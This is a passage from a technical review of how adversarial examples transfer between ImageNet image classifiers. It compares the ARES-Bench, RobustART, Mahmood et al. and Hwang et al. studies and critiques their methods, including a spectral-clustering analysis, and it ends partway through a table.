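The counts include the three models that were first trained without labels: a ResNet-50 (74.6%) and two ViTs (83.6% and 85.1%). XCiT applies attention across feature channels instead of patches, and T2T merges neighbouring patches in stages.

One heatmap covers the 36 models and another covers the 19 adversarially trained ones. Excluding their diagonals, they contain 1,260 and 342 ordered pairs. Neither includes the other 1,368 of the 2,970 possible pairs, which combine a model from each group. ARES-Bench therefore has no data on how well examples from adversarially trained sources transfer to ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues later found that such examples transfer to those targets unusually well.

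The attack was VMI-FGSM with ε = 8/255, 20 steps and 10 random neighbours per step. Since β was 1.5, a neighbour's pixel values could differ from the current image's by up to 12/255. This is more than the budget, but the neighbours only help choose the direction of the step, and the adversarial image itself stays within 8/255.

Liu and colleagues describe which families do best in the heatmaps but don't quote a rate for any pair. ConvNeXts were the best sources, and ViTs were generally the hardest targets. Transformers as a whole resisted transferred examples much better than convolutional networks did, and transfer between the two types was weaker than within either type.

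They repeated the experiment with four other attacks. One was MI-FGSM, and the other three added random resizing, a smoothed gradient, or copies of the image at several brightness levels. ConvNeXts remained the best sources and ViTs the hardest targets, so those two results do not depend on variance tuning.

### Why ConvNeXts might be good sources

Liu and colleagues suggest that a ConvNeXt's gradients carry information typical of both convolutional networks and transformers. They did not test this, but comparing the ConvNeXts with the Swins in the same collection can help check some simpler explanations. ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S have the same clean accuracy, 83.2%, and almost the same number of parameters, 48 and 47 million. The next larger ConvNeXt and Swin have 84 million parameters each and accuracies of 83.8% and 83.4%. Both families are also normally trained with most of the same modern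 techniques, such as blending pairs of training images. If the ConvNeXts beat these Swins individually, as the overall ranking suggests, then accuracy, size and those techniques are unlikely to be the reason.

The make-up of the collection may slightly favor ConvNeXts over VGGs. Five of a ConvNeXt's 35 targets are other ConvNeXts, while two of a VGG's are other VGGs. If a shared family added 30 points to the fooling rate, it would raise a ConvNeXt's average by 4.3 points and a VGG's by 1.7. That 2.6-point difference might change the order of two models with close averages, but it could not produce a large lead.

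Adversarial examples made on VGGs transferred best in the matrix of Su and colleagues, but they do not rank first here. More than half of the 36 targets are transformers, so a source that works only on convolutional networks cannot have a high average transfer rate. Examples made on VGGs may still transfer to convolutional networks as well as before.

### The hardest targets are not the most accurate

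Accuracy on clean images does not by itself explain which networks are hard to fool. The normally trained ViT-L labels 75.2% of clean images correctly and ConvNeXt-L labels 84.3%, but the normally trained ConvNeXts, Swins and XCiTs are not all harder to fool than the normally trained ViTs. Lower accuracy does not explain resistance either, because the VGGs are the least accurate networks and belong to the type that resisted transfer less well.

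Liu and colleagues do not specify the denominator of their transfer rates, but that choice could not have produced the ViTs' advantage. ViT-L mislabels 24.8% of all images before any attack, compared with 15.7% for ConvNeXt-L, so counting all images would make ViT-L look easier to attack.

A more serious limit is that Liu and colleagues describe their eight ViTs as a group, although the models' accuracies range from 74.4% to 85.8%. The same heatmap includes the most accurate of them, a ViT-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Comparing its column with that of the other ViT-L would be more informative, because the two share a design but differ in accuracy by 10.6 points. Even then, the extra training data could affect transfer in ways unrelated to accuracy.

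The 19 transformers are also more accurate on average than the 17 convolutional networks (82.2% against 78.7%). A plot of all 36 models could therefore show more accurate networks as harder targets even if accuracy made no difference within either type. Parameter count also explains little. ViT-S, which belongs to the hardest family of targets, has 21 million parameters, far fewer than VGG-19's 137 million.

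Among the 19 adversarially trained models, by contrast, those with higher white-box robustness were also harder transfer targets. The ConvNeXts were the hardest of the convolutional networks and the Swins the hardest of the transformers. The more robust models also tended to be more accurate on clean images, with a correlation of 0.94 between clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Swin-L comes first on both measures, with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack, and one of the ResNet-50s comes last, with 63.4% and 30.9%.

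In this group, more accurate models do seem to be harder targets. The denominator could exaggerate the pattern, since that ResNet-50 misclassifies 37% of images without any attack and Swin-L only 20%. The correlation also doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because larger models in most of these families were both more accurate and more robust, and the choice of architecture affected both too.

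### RobustART: 49 architectures and one recipe

Released models may differ in training time, extra data and augmentation, any of which could affect transfer. Tang and colleagues removed most of these differences in their benchmark, RobustART. They trained every architecture for at most 100 passes through the data, with the same learning-rate schedule and the same augmentation (random crops, mirroring and colour changes to the training images). Their experiments took about 20 GPU-years.

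The transfer heatmap has 49 sources and 49 targets, which gives 2,352 ordered pairs excluding the diagonal. The attack was FGSM with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same as in ARES-Bench. It used one gradient per image, compared with 220 in ARES-Bench. Tang and colleagues sorted most of the architectures into three groups.

| Group | Families | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Common CNNs (convolutional neural networks) | ResNet, ResNeXt, WideResNet, DenseNet, RegNetX, RepVGG | 19 |
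| Lightweight CNNs | MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3, ShuffleNetV2 | 13 |
| Non-CNNs | ViT, DeiT, MLP-Mixer | 7 |
| Exceptions | Swin, ViTAE | 5 |
| In none of the groups | EfficientNet | 5 |

In most cases, examples from a model's own group fooled it more easily than examples from the other two groups. Common and lightweight CNNs fall into separate groups, which suggests that convolution alone does not produce strong transfer. All seven models in the third group cut the image into patches of one fixed size. DeiT is essentially a ViT with a training method that needs less data, but MLP-Mixers have no attention, so attention cannot be what unites the group.

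Swin and ViTAE, a transformer with added convolutions, were exceptions to the pattern. They were harder to fool with examples from other families than the other transformers were, and their own examples transferred better to other families. In the additive model, that means a lower target effect and a higher source effect. Tang and colleagues suspect that these designs combine properties of convolutional networks and transformers. Liu and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for the ConvNeXts' strength as sources, so the idea has some support from two collections, though neither team tested it directly.

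### RobustART's findings on size are about white-box attacks

Tang and colleagues also studied how white-box robustness changes with size, which does not show whether large networks are harder transfer targets.

In most families, such as the ResNets and RegNetXs, larger models were both more accurate and more robust. This did not always hold for the lightweight families or for EfficientNets. From EfficientNet-B0 to B4, robustness to PGD fell when the budget limited the change to each pixel, but rose when it limited the total change (the ℓ<sub>1</sub> or ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm).

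Tang and colleagues suspect the input size, which grows from 224 pixels in B0 to 240 in B1 and 260 in B2. The linear model from the first section shows how this could work. With *n* inputs and weights of size *m*, the largest possible shift in the output is

$$\varepsilon m n\ \ (\ell_\infty),\qquad \varepsilon m\sqrt{n}\ \ (\ell_2),\qquad \varepsilon m\ \ (\ell_1)$$

If *m* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the input grows, the shift grows as √*n* under the per-pixel limit, stays the same under ℓ<sub>2</sub> and shrinks under ℓ<sub>1</sub>. From B0 to B2, *n* increases by 35%, so a per-pixel attack would produce a 16% larger shift. A real EfficientNet is not linear, and its depth and width also change, but the linear model explains why the trend could reverse under one kind of budget and not another.

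Tang and colleagues also tested about 1,200 networks from neural architecture search, which automates network design. They trained three large "supernets" and sampled smaller networks from them. They used 600 samples to study overall size and varied one property at a time in the other 600, with 50 samples from each supernet for each property. Larger networks were more robust in the two ResNet supernets but not in the MobileNetV3 one. Larger inputs reduced robustness in all three, which fits the explanation for EfficientNets. The transfer heatmap includes none of these networks.

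Architecture also affected robustness when size and accuracy were about equal. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same parameter count and clean accuracy, but their robustness to PGD at 0.5/255 was 36.6% and 23.7%, respectively.

### What the shared recipe controls and what it costs

In separate experiments, Tang and colleagues showed how much training alone can change robustness to attack. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain, raised the PGD robustness of an MLP-Mixer from 0.2% to 8.3% at 2/255. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered worst-case robustness, as did extra augmentation in most cases. These techniques might also affect transfer. If the released ViTs had been trained with different techniques from the released ResNets, a block in the heatmap could come from the training rather than the architecture.

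The groups in RobustART appeared without such differences, which makes the architectural explanation more convincing. However, Tang and colleagues still trained the CNNs with the optimiser SGD and the transformers and Mixers with AdamW, because transformers fail to train properly with SGD. In their tests, switching MobileNetV3-x1.4 from SGD to AdamW raised its PGD robustness from 11.4% to 21.6%, while the same switch usually made ResNets and RegNetXs less robust. But the optimiser cannot explain every group. Common and lightweight CNNs both used SGD yet formed separate groups, and Swin and ViTAE used AdamW yet did not behave like the ViTs.

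The main drawback of the shared recipe is that it suits some architectures much better than others. ResNet-50 reaches 76.3% clean accuracy with it, but ViT-B/16 reaches only 66.7%. Results from the two surveys show how much a ViT-B's accuracy depends on its training.

| Training of ViT-B | Survey | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | RobustART | 66.7% |
| Recipe designed for ViTs | RobustART | 75.1% |
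| Normal training | ARES-Bench | 75.8% |
| Pre-training without labels | ARES-Bench | 83.6% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | ARES-Bench | 84.6% |

Under the shared recipe, ViT-B/16 is almost 10 points less accurate than ResNet-50, whereas the normally trained versions in ARES-Bench are about equally accurate, at 75.8% and 75.9%. Training models with the same recipe can therefore widen the accuracy gap between them. It also produces versions of some architectures that nobody would use in practice, so released weights are more informative about how deployed models respond to transferred attacks.

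The two surveys also disagree about which transformers are hardest to fool. In ARES-Bench the ViTs resisted transferred examples best, while Tang and colleagues describe Swin and ViTAE as more resistant than the other transformers to examples from other families. Two possible reasons are the difference between the FGSM and VMI-FGSM attacks and the shared training recipe, which hurt ViT-B/16 badly but left Swin-B with the fifth-highest clean accuracy of the 49 models. Tang and colleagues' ranking of the transformers is also not very clear, because they call the robustness of Swin and ViTAE "moderate", which is hard to reconcile with their description.

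Mistakes on unperturbed images are a less likely reason. Tang and colleagues' robustness scores appear to count only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, since one adversarially trained ViT-B/16 has a worst-case score of 75.8%, above its clean accuracy of 74.7%. If the transfer heatmap also counts only those images, the ViTs' low accuracy does not automatically raise their fooling rates.

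### A check on seven models

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) includes a smaller ImageNet matrix with a number for every pair of models. It covers three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets pre-trained on a larger dataset. One of the BiT models, BiT-152x4, has 152 layers and is four times the usual width. Two of the ViTs are ViT-Ls, one with an input size of 224 pixels and the other 512.

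For each pair, Mahmood and colleagues selected 1,000 images that both models label correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM at about 16/255 and reported the highest of the three fooling rates. Their text and caption are inconsistent about which axis holds the sources, but the examples they discuss show that the sources are in the rows. The table adds source and target effects from a least-squares fit.

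| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | BiT-50 | BiT-152x4 | ViT-B | ViT-L (224) | ViT-L (512) | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 86.7 | 55.3 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 | +6.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.4 | – | 54.1 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 | +7.4 |
| BiT-50 | 24.7 | 18.7 | – | 24.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 | −16.9 |
| BiT-152x4 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 28.0 | – | 8.2 | 7.6 | 13.5 | −22.0 |
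| ViT-B | 44.0 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | – | 89.1 | 39.6 | +12.6 |
| ViT-L (224) | 43.7 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 90.9 | – | 64.5 | +17.1 |
| ViT-L (512) | 28.4 | 23.2 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 43.4 | – | −4.3 |
| Target effect | +7.8 | +4.0 | +5.2 | −11.7 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −4.7 | *m* = 34.1 |
| Clean accuracy | 74.5 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 85.4 | |

On average, the convolutional sources fool convolutional targets on 38.3% of images and ViTs on 16.8%. The ViT sources fool ViTs on 59.3% and convolutional targets on 34.7%. As in ARES-Bench, transfer is weaker across the two types than within them. Nearly all of the barrier is from convolutional sources to ViT targets, since ViT examples fool convolutional networks almost as often as convolutional examples do.

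The ViTs' ranking as targets therefore depends on the choice of sources. They are hard to fool with examples made on convolutional networks and easy to fool with examples made on other ViTs, and these two tendencies roughly cancel in the target effects of ViT-B and the 224-pixel ViT-L. In ARES-Bench, 17 of the 36 sources are convolutional and only eight are ViTs, which makes ViTs look more robust as targets.

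Family effects can be very large here. Transfer rates between the two ResNets, and between ViT-B and the 224-pixel ViT-L, are at least 40 points higher in both directions than the source and target effects predict. Rates between the two BiTs are also higher than predicted, by 19 points in one direction and 11 in the other. Mahmood and colleagues single out this pair as an exception because the rates are only 24.9% and 28.0%, but the predicted rates are even lower because both BiTs are very poor sources and one is also the hardest target.

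The rates in the BiT-152x4 column, however, all lie between 24.4% and 27.4%, and differences that small could come from sampling error alone. Perhaps any perturbation of this strength makes the model misclassify about a quarter of the images, whatever its source. If so, the rate from BiT-50 is not a result of the two models belonging to the same family. A test with random noise would help settle this.

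In this matrix, the more accurate models were harder to fool, the opposite of the pattern among the normally trained ViTs in ARES-Bench. Clean accuracy and target effect have a correlation of −0.89 across the seven models, and the two most accurate models, one of them convolutional, are the two hardest targets. But seven models from three families are too few to separate accuracy from other traits that vary with it, such as pre-training and width. The ResNets are the least accurate and had no pre-training on a larger dataset, while BiT-152x4 is both accurate and unusually wide.

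Input size may also matter. The 512-pixel ViT-L is 3.4 points more accurate than the 224-pixel one, but its target effect is 5.0 points lower and its source effect is 21.4 points lower. Fitting an image made for one size to a network that takes the other may weaken the perturbation in both directions.

The three studies also differ on white-box robustness. Tang and colleagues found transformers more robust than CNNs, but Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the attacks' perturbation budgets. At about 16/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of all seven models to 0%, so their robustness could not be compared, while Tang and colleagues used budgets as small as 0.5/255.

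### Weak transfer does not rule out a shared weakness

Even where a cell is low, a different perturbation might fool both models. Mahmood and colleagues looked for one with an attack that uses the gradients of a convolutional network *k* and a transformer *v* together:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_s\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\alpha_k\,\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x_t} + \alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

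Here ε<sub>s</sub> is the step size, *L* is each model's loss, and the weights α balance the two models. The map φ<sub>v</sub> multiplies the transformer's gradient pixel by pixel, so the parts of the image that receive more attention have more influence.

They tested the combined attack on a system that passes each image to either the 512-pixel ViT-L or BiT-152x4 at random. Examples made on the ViT-L alone should fool this system about 63% of the time, the average of 100% on the ViT-L and 26.3% on the BiT. The combined attack succeeded 91.8% of the time. If that is the average of the two models' fooling rates, at least 83.6% of the images must fool both. So most images had a perturbation within the budget that fooled both models, even though examples made on one seldom fooled the other.

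### No larger matrix found

Searches of arXiv up to December 2026 found no complete ImageNet matrix larger than the 69-model one by Hwang and colleagues. Several studies test many models but not every pair. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) uses 48 models and 100 images but excludes sources from the target's own family. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares many attacks on eight models and five defences, mostly with ResNet-50 as the only source.

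*NAT* (2025) uses 41 targets to evaluate one new attack rather than to compare sources. With a single attempt per image, the attack's average success rate was 84.0% on 16 convolutional networks, 53.6% on designs that mix convolution with attention, and 25.0% on seven transformers.

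## Grouping 69 models of similar accuracy by how attacks transfer

Hwang and colleagues presented their matrix of 69 models at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision as a way to measure how similar networks are. Each of the 2,346 pairs of models gets one score that combines both directions of transfer.

The weights come from PyTorch Image Models (timm), an open library of trained networks. Hwang and colleagues used only models with a clean accuracy between 79% and 83%. They excluded models trained on extra data or by distillation (where one network learns to copy another's answers), and models with input sizes below 200 or above 300 pixels. They attacked 5,000 images using 50-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and resized the adversarial image when the source and target models took different input sizes.

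The paper gives the step size as 0.1 without a unit. If that is a fraction of the budget, each step moves a pixel by 0.8/255. If it is on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the step is 25.5/255, and every step would send each pixel to the edge of the allowed range. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which unit was used.

### What the accuracy band controls

Clean accuracy in the matrix of Su and colleagues ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%, so weak transfer between two models could reflect a large gap in their quality. The 69 models here all have accuracies between 79% and 83%, which mostly rules out that explanation. The narrow range also keeps the denominators similar, because each transfer rate counts only the images that both models label correctly, and for any two of these models that must be between 58% and 83% of the images.

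Restricting the models to a four-point accuracy range also prevents the study from testing whether accuracy affects transfer, because the variation is too small. A wider range alone would not have been enough, because the score averages both directions of transfer and so cannot distinguish a model whose adversarial examples fool others from one that is easily fooled.

The accuracy band also affects which models appear. It contains no VGGs or DenseNets, whose most accurate members in ARES-Bench reach only 72.2% and 77.4%. ResNet-50 reached 76.3% with the shared recipe of Tang and colleagues, so the version here must have been trained with a better one. The models' similar accuracy is therefore partly due to differences in training, which remain a possible cause of any groups.

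### From two fooling rates to one score

Let *F*<sub>AB</sub> be the fooling rate on the images that both models label correctly, with A as the source and B as the target. Hwang and colleagues average the two directions, convert the result to a percentage and take its natural logarithm. They call the result Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT):

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\ln\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\;100\times\frac{F_{AB}+F_{BA}}{2}\right\}\right]$$

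The small constant ε<sub>s</sub>, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If each model's examples always fool the other, the score is ln 100 = 4.61. An average fooling rate of 50% gives 3.91, and 10% gives 2.30. Raising *e* to the power of the score gives back the rate in percent.

When the score is an average over many pairs, averaging the logarithms of their rates and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the rates are equal. For example, two pairs with rates of 5% and 45% have an ordinary mean of 25% but a geometric mean of 15%.

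The average score across all 69 architectures is 2.73, which corresponds to a geometric mean of about 15%. The ordinary mean must be somewhat higher, and would be about 17% if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Hwang and colleagues also interpret the score as a measure of how far apart two networks' decision boundaries are. If an attack moved an image just past A's boundary and stopped, and B also mislabelled that image, B's boundary would have to be nearby. But PGD with a fixed number of steps keeps raising the loss after the image crosses the boundary, so a high score can also mean that the images ended up far beyond both boundaries.

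### Training the same architecture again

To separate the effects of architecture and training, Hwang and colleagues calculated the same score among ResNet-50s and among ViT-Ss that differed only in how they were trained. The last column shows their averages converted back to rates.

| What differs | Number of models | Average SAT | Geometric mean fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: random seed | 21 | 4.23 | 69% |
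| ResNet-50: learning rate and similar settings | 28 | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50: training recipe | 22 | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S: random seed | 16 | 4.21 | 67% |
| ViT-S: learning rate and similar settings | 9 | 4.22 | 68% |
| ViT-S: training recipe | 7 | 3.44 | 31% |
| Architecture | 69 | 2.73 | 15% |

Roughly a third of the adversarial images made on one ResNet-50 fail to fool another that differs only in its random seed, so 69% is a more realistic ceiling for similarity than 100%. The figure depends on the attack. The iterated attack of Kurakin and colleagues, which pushed each image towards its least likely label, transferred much less often between two Inception-v3s, even though its budget was twice as large.

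Changing the training recipe has a much larger effect than changing the seed. The ResNet-50 recipes include several ways of blending or masking training images, ten versions of an improved training procedure, and two recipes that use about a billion unlabelled images. The ViT-S recipes include three that first train the network without labels.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that training matters less than architecture, and the averages fall in that order, but training still has a sizeable effect. For ResNet-50, changing the training recipe lowers the transfer rate from 69% to 26%. This is about four-fifths of the drop from 69% to the 15% found across architectures, or about two-thirds on the logarithmic scale. For ViT-S, the corresponding shares are about 70% and 50%. The 69 architectures also differ in their training recipes, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, so the 15% reflects both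 influences.

Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the effect of the training recipe. Some of the recipes are more extreme than any among the 69 models, which exclude any trained on extra data. The 22 ResNet-50s are also not quite identical in design. One is a "C" version from the GluonCV library, and the 101-layer C version replaces the usual first layer with three smaller ones. If the 50-layer version does the same, some of the difference attributed to training comes from architecture.

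A cleaner experiment would train several architectures with each of several recipes and directly compare the effects of architecture and recipe. Tang and colleagues trained their models with a shared recipe, which covers one part of this design. Their groups suggest that architecture has its own effect, but do not show how large it is for released models.

### How spectral clustering forms groups

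Hwang and colleagues sorted the 69 models into groups by spectral clustering, which works on any table of pairwise similarities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the SAT scores in a matrix *A*, so that *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of models *i* and *j*.
2. Add up each row and place the totals on the diagonal of a second matrix, *D*.
3. Combine *A* and *D* into one matrix and compute ten of its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every model, so every model gets ten coordinates.
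4. Group models with similar coordinates by K-means, which looks for ten centres that lie close to the models around them. Hwang and colleagues ran this step 100 times and kept the best result.

Their description of the third step is confusing. They define the matrix as *L* = *D* − *A*, known as the graph Laplacian, and take the eigenvectors with the ten largest eigenvalues. The usual method takes the smallest, for a reason that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, derives from this identity:

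$$f^{\top}Lf=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the number assigned to model *i*. The sum is small when similar models get similar numbers, as clustering requires. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues instead give similar models very different numbers.

For example, suppose there are four models. Models 1 and 2 have a similarity of 4, as do models 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 2. With zeros on the diagonal of *A*, each row adds up to 8.

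| Numbers given to the four models | Effect | Eigenvalue of *D* − *A* | Eigenvalue of *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>*AD*<sup>−1/2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Treats all models alike | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | Separates the two pairs | 8 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | Splits the first pair | 12 | −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | Splits the second pair | 12 | −0.5 |

The two smallest eigenvalues of *D* − *A* give the correct grouping, and the two largest split each pair of similar models. For the matrix in the last column, the two largest eigenvalues give the correct grouping.

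Ng, Jordan and Weiss use that last matrix in *On Spectral Clustering*, which Hwang and colleagues cite for their method. Ng and colleagues explain in a footnote that subtracting the matrix from the identity matrix gives a normalised Laplacian. The subtraction leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but turns each eigenvalue λ into 1 − λ, so the largest eigenvalues become the smallest.

Hwang and colleagues confirm in their appendix that they used a normalised Laplacian, but they also refer to the largest eigenvectors. They probably ran the standard method and mixed two conventions when describing it. The results support this because similarity is higher within their clusters than between them, and taking eigenvectors from the wrong end of the spectrum would have tended to separate similar models.

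Normalisation is particularly useful for transfer data because, in the additive model, a two-way average still contains both models' source and target effects. A model that is both a strong source and an easy target therefore looks similar to every other model. Normalisation reduces this bias by dividing each score by the square root of the product of the two models' row totals.

The number of clusters could also affect the grouping. Hwang and colleagues set it to ten without explaining why. Von Luxburg describes a common check, looking for a large gap after the first *k* eigenvalues, but warns that the gap is often unclear when clusters overlap. Overlap seems likely here because the heatmap of SAT scores has only a weak block pattern, and the clearer blocks appear after the models have been converted to their ten coordinates.

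The other choice is to take the logarithm of the fooling rates. Rates of 69% and 15% differ by a factor of 4.5, but their scores differ by a factor of only 1.5. Clustering the rates themselves would give more weight to the most similar pairs and might move some models to different groups, especially those near the edge of a group.

### Ten clusters and the layers that read the image

The table lists all ten clusters, with features taken from the component tables of Hwang and colleagues. Many clusters differ in the stem, the first few layers of a network, which turn pixels into a smaller grid of features. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while the usual ResNet stem slides a 7×7 filter across it.

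| Cluster | Models | Main features in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConViT-B, CrossViT-B, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ViT-S, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | 16×16 patches |
| 2 | Swin-T, S3 (Swin-T), ConvNeXt-T, Twins-PCPVT-B, Twins-SVT-S, CoaT-Lite Small, NesT-T, ResMLP-B24 | 4×4 patches, except ResMLP-B24 (8×8) |
| 3 | XCiT-T12, XCiT-M24, PiT-S, PiT-B, TNT-S, Visformer-S, HaloRegNetZ-B | Mostly transformers and hybrids, with various stems |
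| 4 | HaloNet-50, LambdaResNet-50, BoTNet-26, GC-ResNeXt-50, ECA-HaloNeXt-26, ECA-BoTNeXt-26 | 256-pixel input; three 3×3 convolutions followed by pooling |
| 5 | LamHaloBoTNet-50, Halo2BoTNet-50, SE-BoTNet-33, SE-HaloNet-33, GC-ResNet-50, ECA-ResNet-33 | 256-pixel input; three 3×3 convolutions without pooling |
| 6 | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-50 (GN), ResNet-50 (BlurPool), ResNet-V2-50, ResNet-V2-101, ResNeXt-50, Wide ResNet-50, SE-ResNet-50, SE-ResNeXt-50, DPN-107, Xception-65 | 7×7 convolution, except Xception-65 |
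| 7 | EfficientNet-B2, FBNetV3-G, ReXNet, RegNetY-32, MixNet-XL, NF-RegNet-B1 | Automated design; one 3×3 convolution |
| 8 | ConvMixer, ResNeSt-50, NFNet-L0, PoolFormer-M48, ResNet-V2-50-D-EVOS, ECA-NFNet-L0 | 224-pixel input, little else |
| 9 | ViT-B (32×32 patches), HRNet-W32, DLA-X-102, RegNetX-320, eSE-VoVNet-39, R26+ViT-S, ResNet-101-C | 224-pixel input, little else |
| 10 | CSPResNet-50, CSPResNeXt-50, CSPDarkNet-53, NF-ResNet-50 | 256-pixel input |

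Some of the clusters roughly match model families. Most of the ResNets are in cluster 6, along with close relatives such as ResNeXt. Size seems to matter little to the grouping. Five pairs of models differ mainly in size: ResNet-50 and 101, ResNet-V2-50 and 101, DeiT-S and B, PiT-S and B, and XCiT-T12 and M24. The two models in each of these pairs share a cluster, whereas only 9.5% of all pairs do. This suggests that making a network larger does not much change the kind of perturbation that fools it. It does not show whether the larger version is easier or harder to fool.

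In other cases, a model's stem predicts its cluster better than its name does. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, but it is in the same cluster as Swin-T and other transformers that start from 4×4 patches. ResMLP-S24 and ResMLP-B24 belong to one family of networks built from fully connected layers, but they are in different clusters, and one uses 16×16 patches while the other uses 8×8. ResNet-101-C, which has three small convolutions in its stem instead of a single 7×7 one, is outside the main ResNet cluster.

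Clusters 4 and 5 are even more closely matched. Both contain convolutional networks with 256-pixel inputs, many with added attention layers, and both have stems of three 3×3 convolutions. Every model in cluster 4 shrinks the grid with a pooling layer after the convolutions, whereas every model in cluster 5 shrinks it with the last convolution. Several of these models are customised versions from timm and may share a recipe, but that would not explain why they split this way.

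ViT-B with 32×32 patches is the strangest case. It is in cluster 9 with five convolutional networks, while ViT-S with 16×16 patches is in cluster 1. The coarse patches may be the reason, since the other transformer in cluster 9, R26+ViT-S, works on an equally coarse grid after passing the image through a small ResNet. But the models in cluster 9 have little else in common, and they may be grouped together only because they fitted nowhere else.

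The keywords that Hwang and colleagues give for each cluster do not help much. Those for cluster 9 include depth-wise convolution and two-dimensional self-attention, but none of its seven models has either. The keyword method treats every entry in the component table as a word, so a feature that all the models in a cluster lack can become a keyword.

Some of the clusters match those of Tang and colleagues, who also grouped ViTs, DeiTs and MLP-Mixers together and Swin separately. ConvNeXt's closeness to Swin is consistent with the suggestion in ARES-Bench that ConvNeXts share properties with transformers, though the two families' similar training could also contribute.

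### Resizing as an alternative explanation

Input size could create clusters even among models with the same weaknesses. Shrinking an image from 256 to 224 pixels blends neighbouring pixels, which can blur a fine perturbation. Su and colleagues found that ordinary resizing can greatly reduce transfer. Attacks between models with the same input size avoid this loss, so those models will look more similar.

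The clusters follow input size closely. Of the 18 models that take 256-pixel images, 16 are in clusters 4, 5 and 10, which contain no models with other input sizes. In 1,064 of the 2,346 pairs, the two models have different input sizes, so images must be resized between them. These pairs make up 13% of the pairs within clusters (28 of 223) and 49% of the pairs between clusters (1,036 of 2,123).

NF-ResNet-50 has the same 7×7 stem as the main ResNets but falls in cluster 10 instead of cluster 6 with them. It takes 256-pixel images and has no normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network in a steady range, and it is hard to tell which of these differences is responsible. ResNet-50 (GN) uses a different kind of normalisation from the standard ResNet-50 but stays in cluster 6, so changing the normalisation does not always move a model. Input size is therefore a plausible reason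 for NF-ResNet-50's position, although removing normalisation is a bigger change than replacing it.

Resizing cannot explain every split, because clusters 4 and 5 have the same input size, as do clusters 2, 3, 8 and 9. A simple test would be to compare only the 48 models that take 224-pixel images and see whether the same groups appear.

### Which components predict similarity

Hwang and colleagues also described each model by 13 components, such as its base architecture, stem, input size, normalisation and activation function (the non-linear function applied between layers). For each pair of models, they recorded which components differed. They trained a gradient boosting model, which adds the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the SAT score from those differences.

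Hwang and colleagues measured the importance of each component by shuffling its values among the pairs ten times and checking how much the predictions changed. They found that base architecture mattered most, followed by the stem, input size and normalisation. Depth-wise and group convolutions, which reduce the computation a network needs, contributed little.

Stem and input size rank high, which is consistent with the clusters. The ranking has the same weakness as the clusters, since input size may rank high partly because the images were resized.

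The ranking is somewhat uncertain because many components occur together. For example, all seven models with 4×4 patches use LayerNorm for normalisation and GELU as the activation function. If two components nearly always change together, the prediction model can use either one, and shuffling one may barely worsen its predictions. Each component's measured importance then depends partly on which one the trees happened to use.

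PiT-S, TNT-S and the ViT-B with 32×32 patches also use LayerNorm and GELU, but none of them falls in cluster 1 or 2. Those two components are therefore not enough to place a model in either cluster, which makes it more likely that the stem has its own effect.

"Base architecture" is also a mixed category. Its five values are convolutional network, transformer, MLP-Mixer, hybrid and network from an automated search. The last describes how the design was found rather than how it works, so EfficientNet-B2 counts as different from ResNet-50 even though both are convolutional. The analysis records only whether two values differ, so it treats this pair the same as a ResNet and a ViT.

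### Other attacks and other images

To check that the scores did not depend on PGD, Hwang and colleagues repeated the measurement with other attacks on eight of the models. Across the 28 pairs, PGD and AutoAttack scores had a correlation of 0.98. They report similar agreement for MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and an attack restricted to smooth, low-frequency changes. They also tried Patch-Fool, an attack designed for transformers, with ViT-S as the source and the other 68 models as targets. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those from PGD.

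These checks show that the order of the pairs is fairly stable, but a high correlation does not mean the fooling rates were the same. The eight models also test the clusters only to a limited extent. Three are in cluster 2 and the other five are each in a different cluster, so only three of the 28 pairs compare models from the same cluster. None of the eight models belongs to clusters 3, 4, 9 or 10.

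The choice of images had little effect at the sample size used. Hwang and colleagues measured the two-way fooling rate between ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T on ten sets of images and calculated its standard deviation.

| Images per set | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
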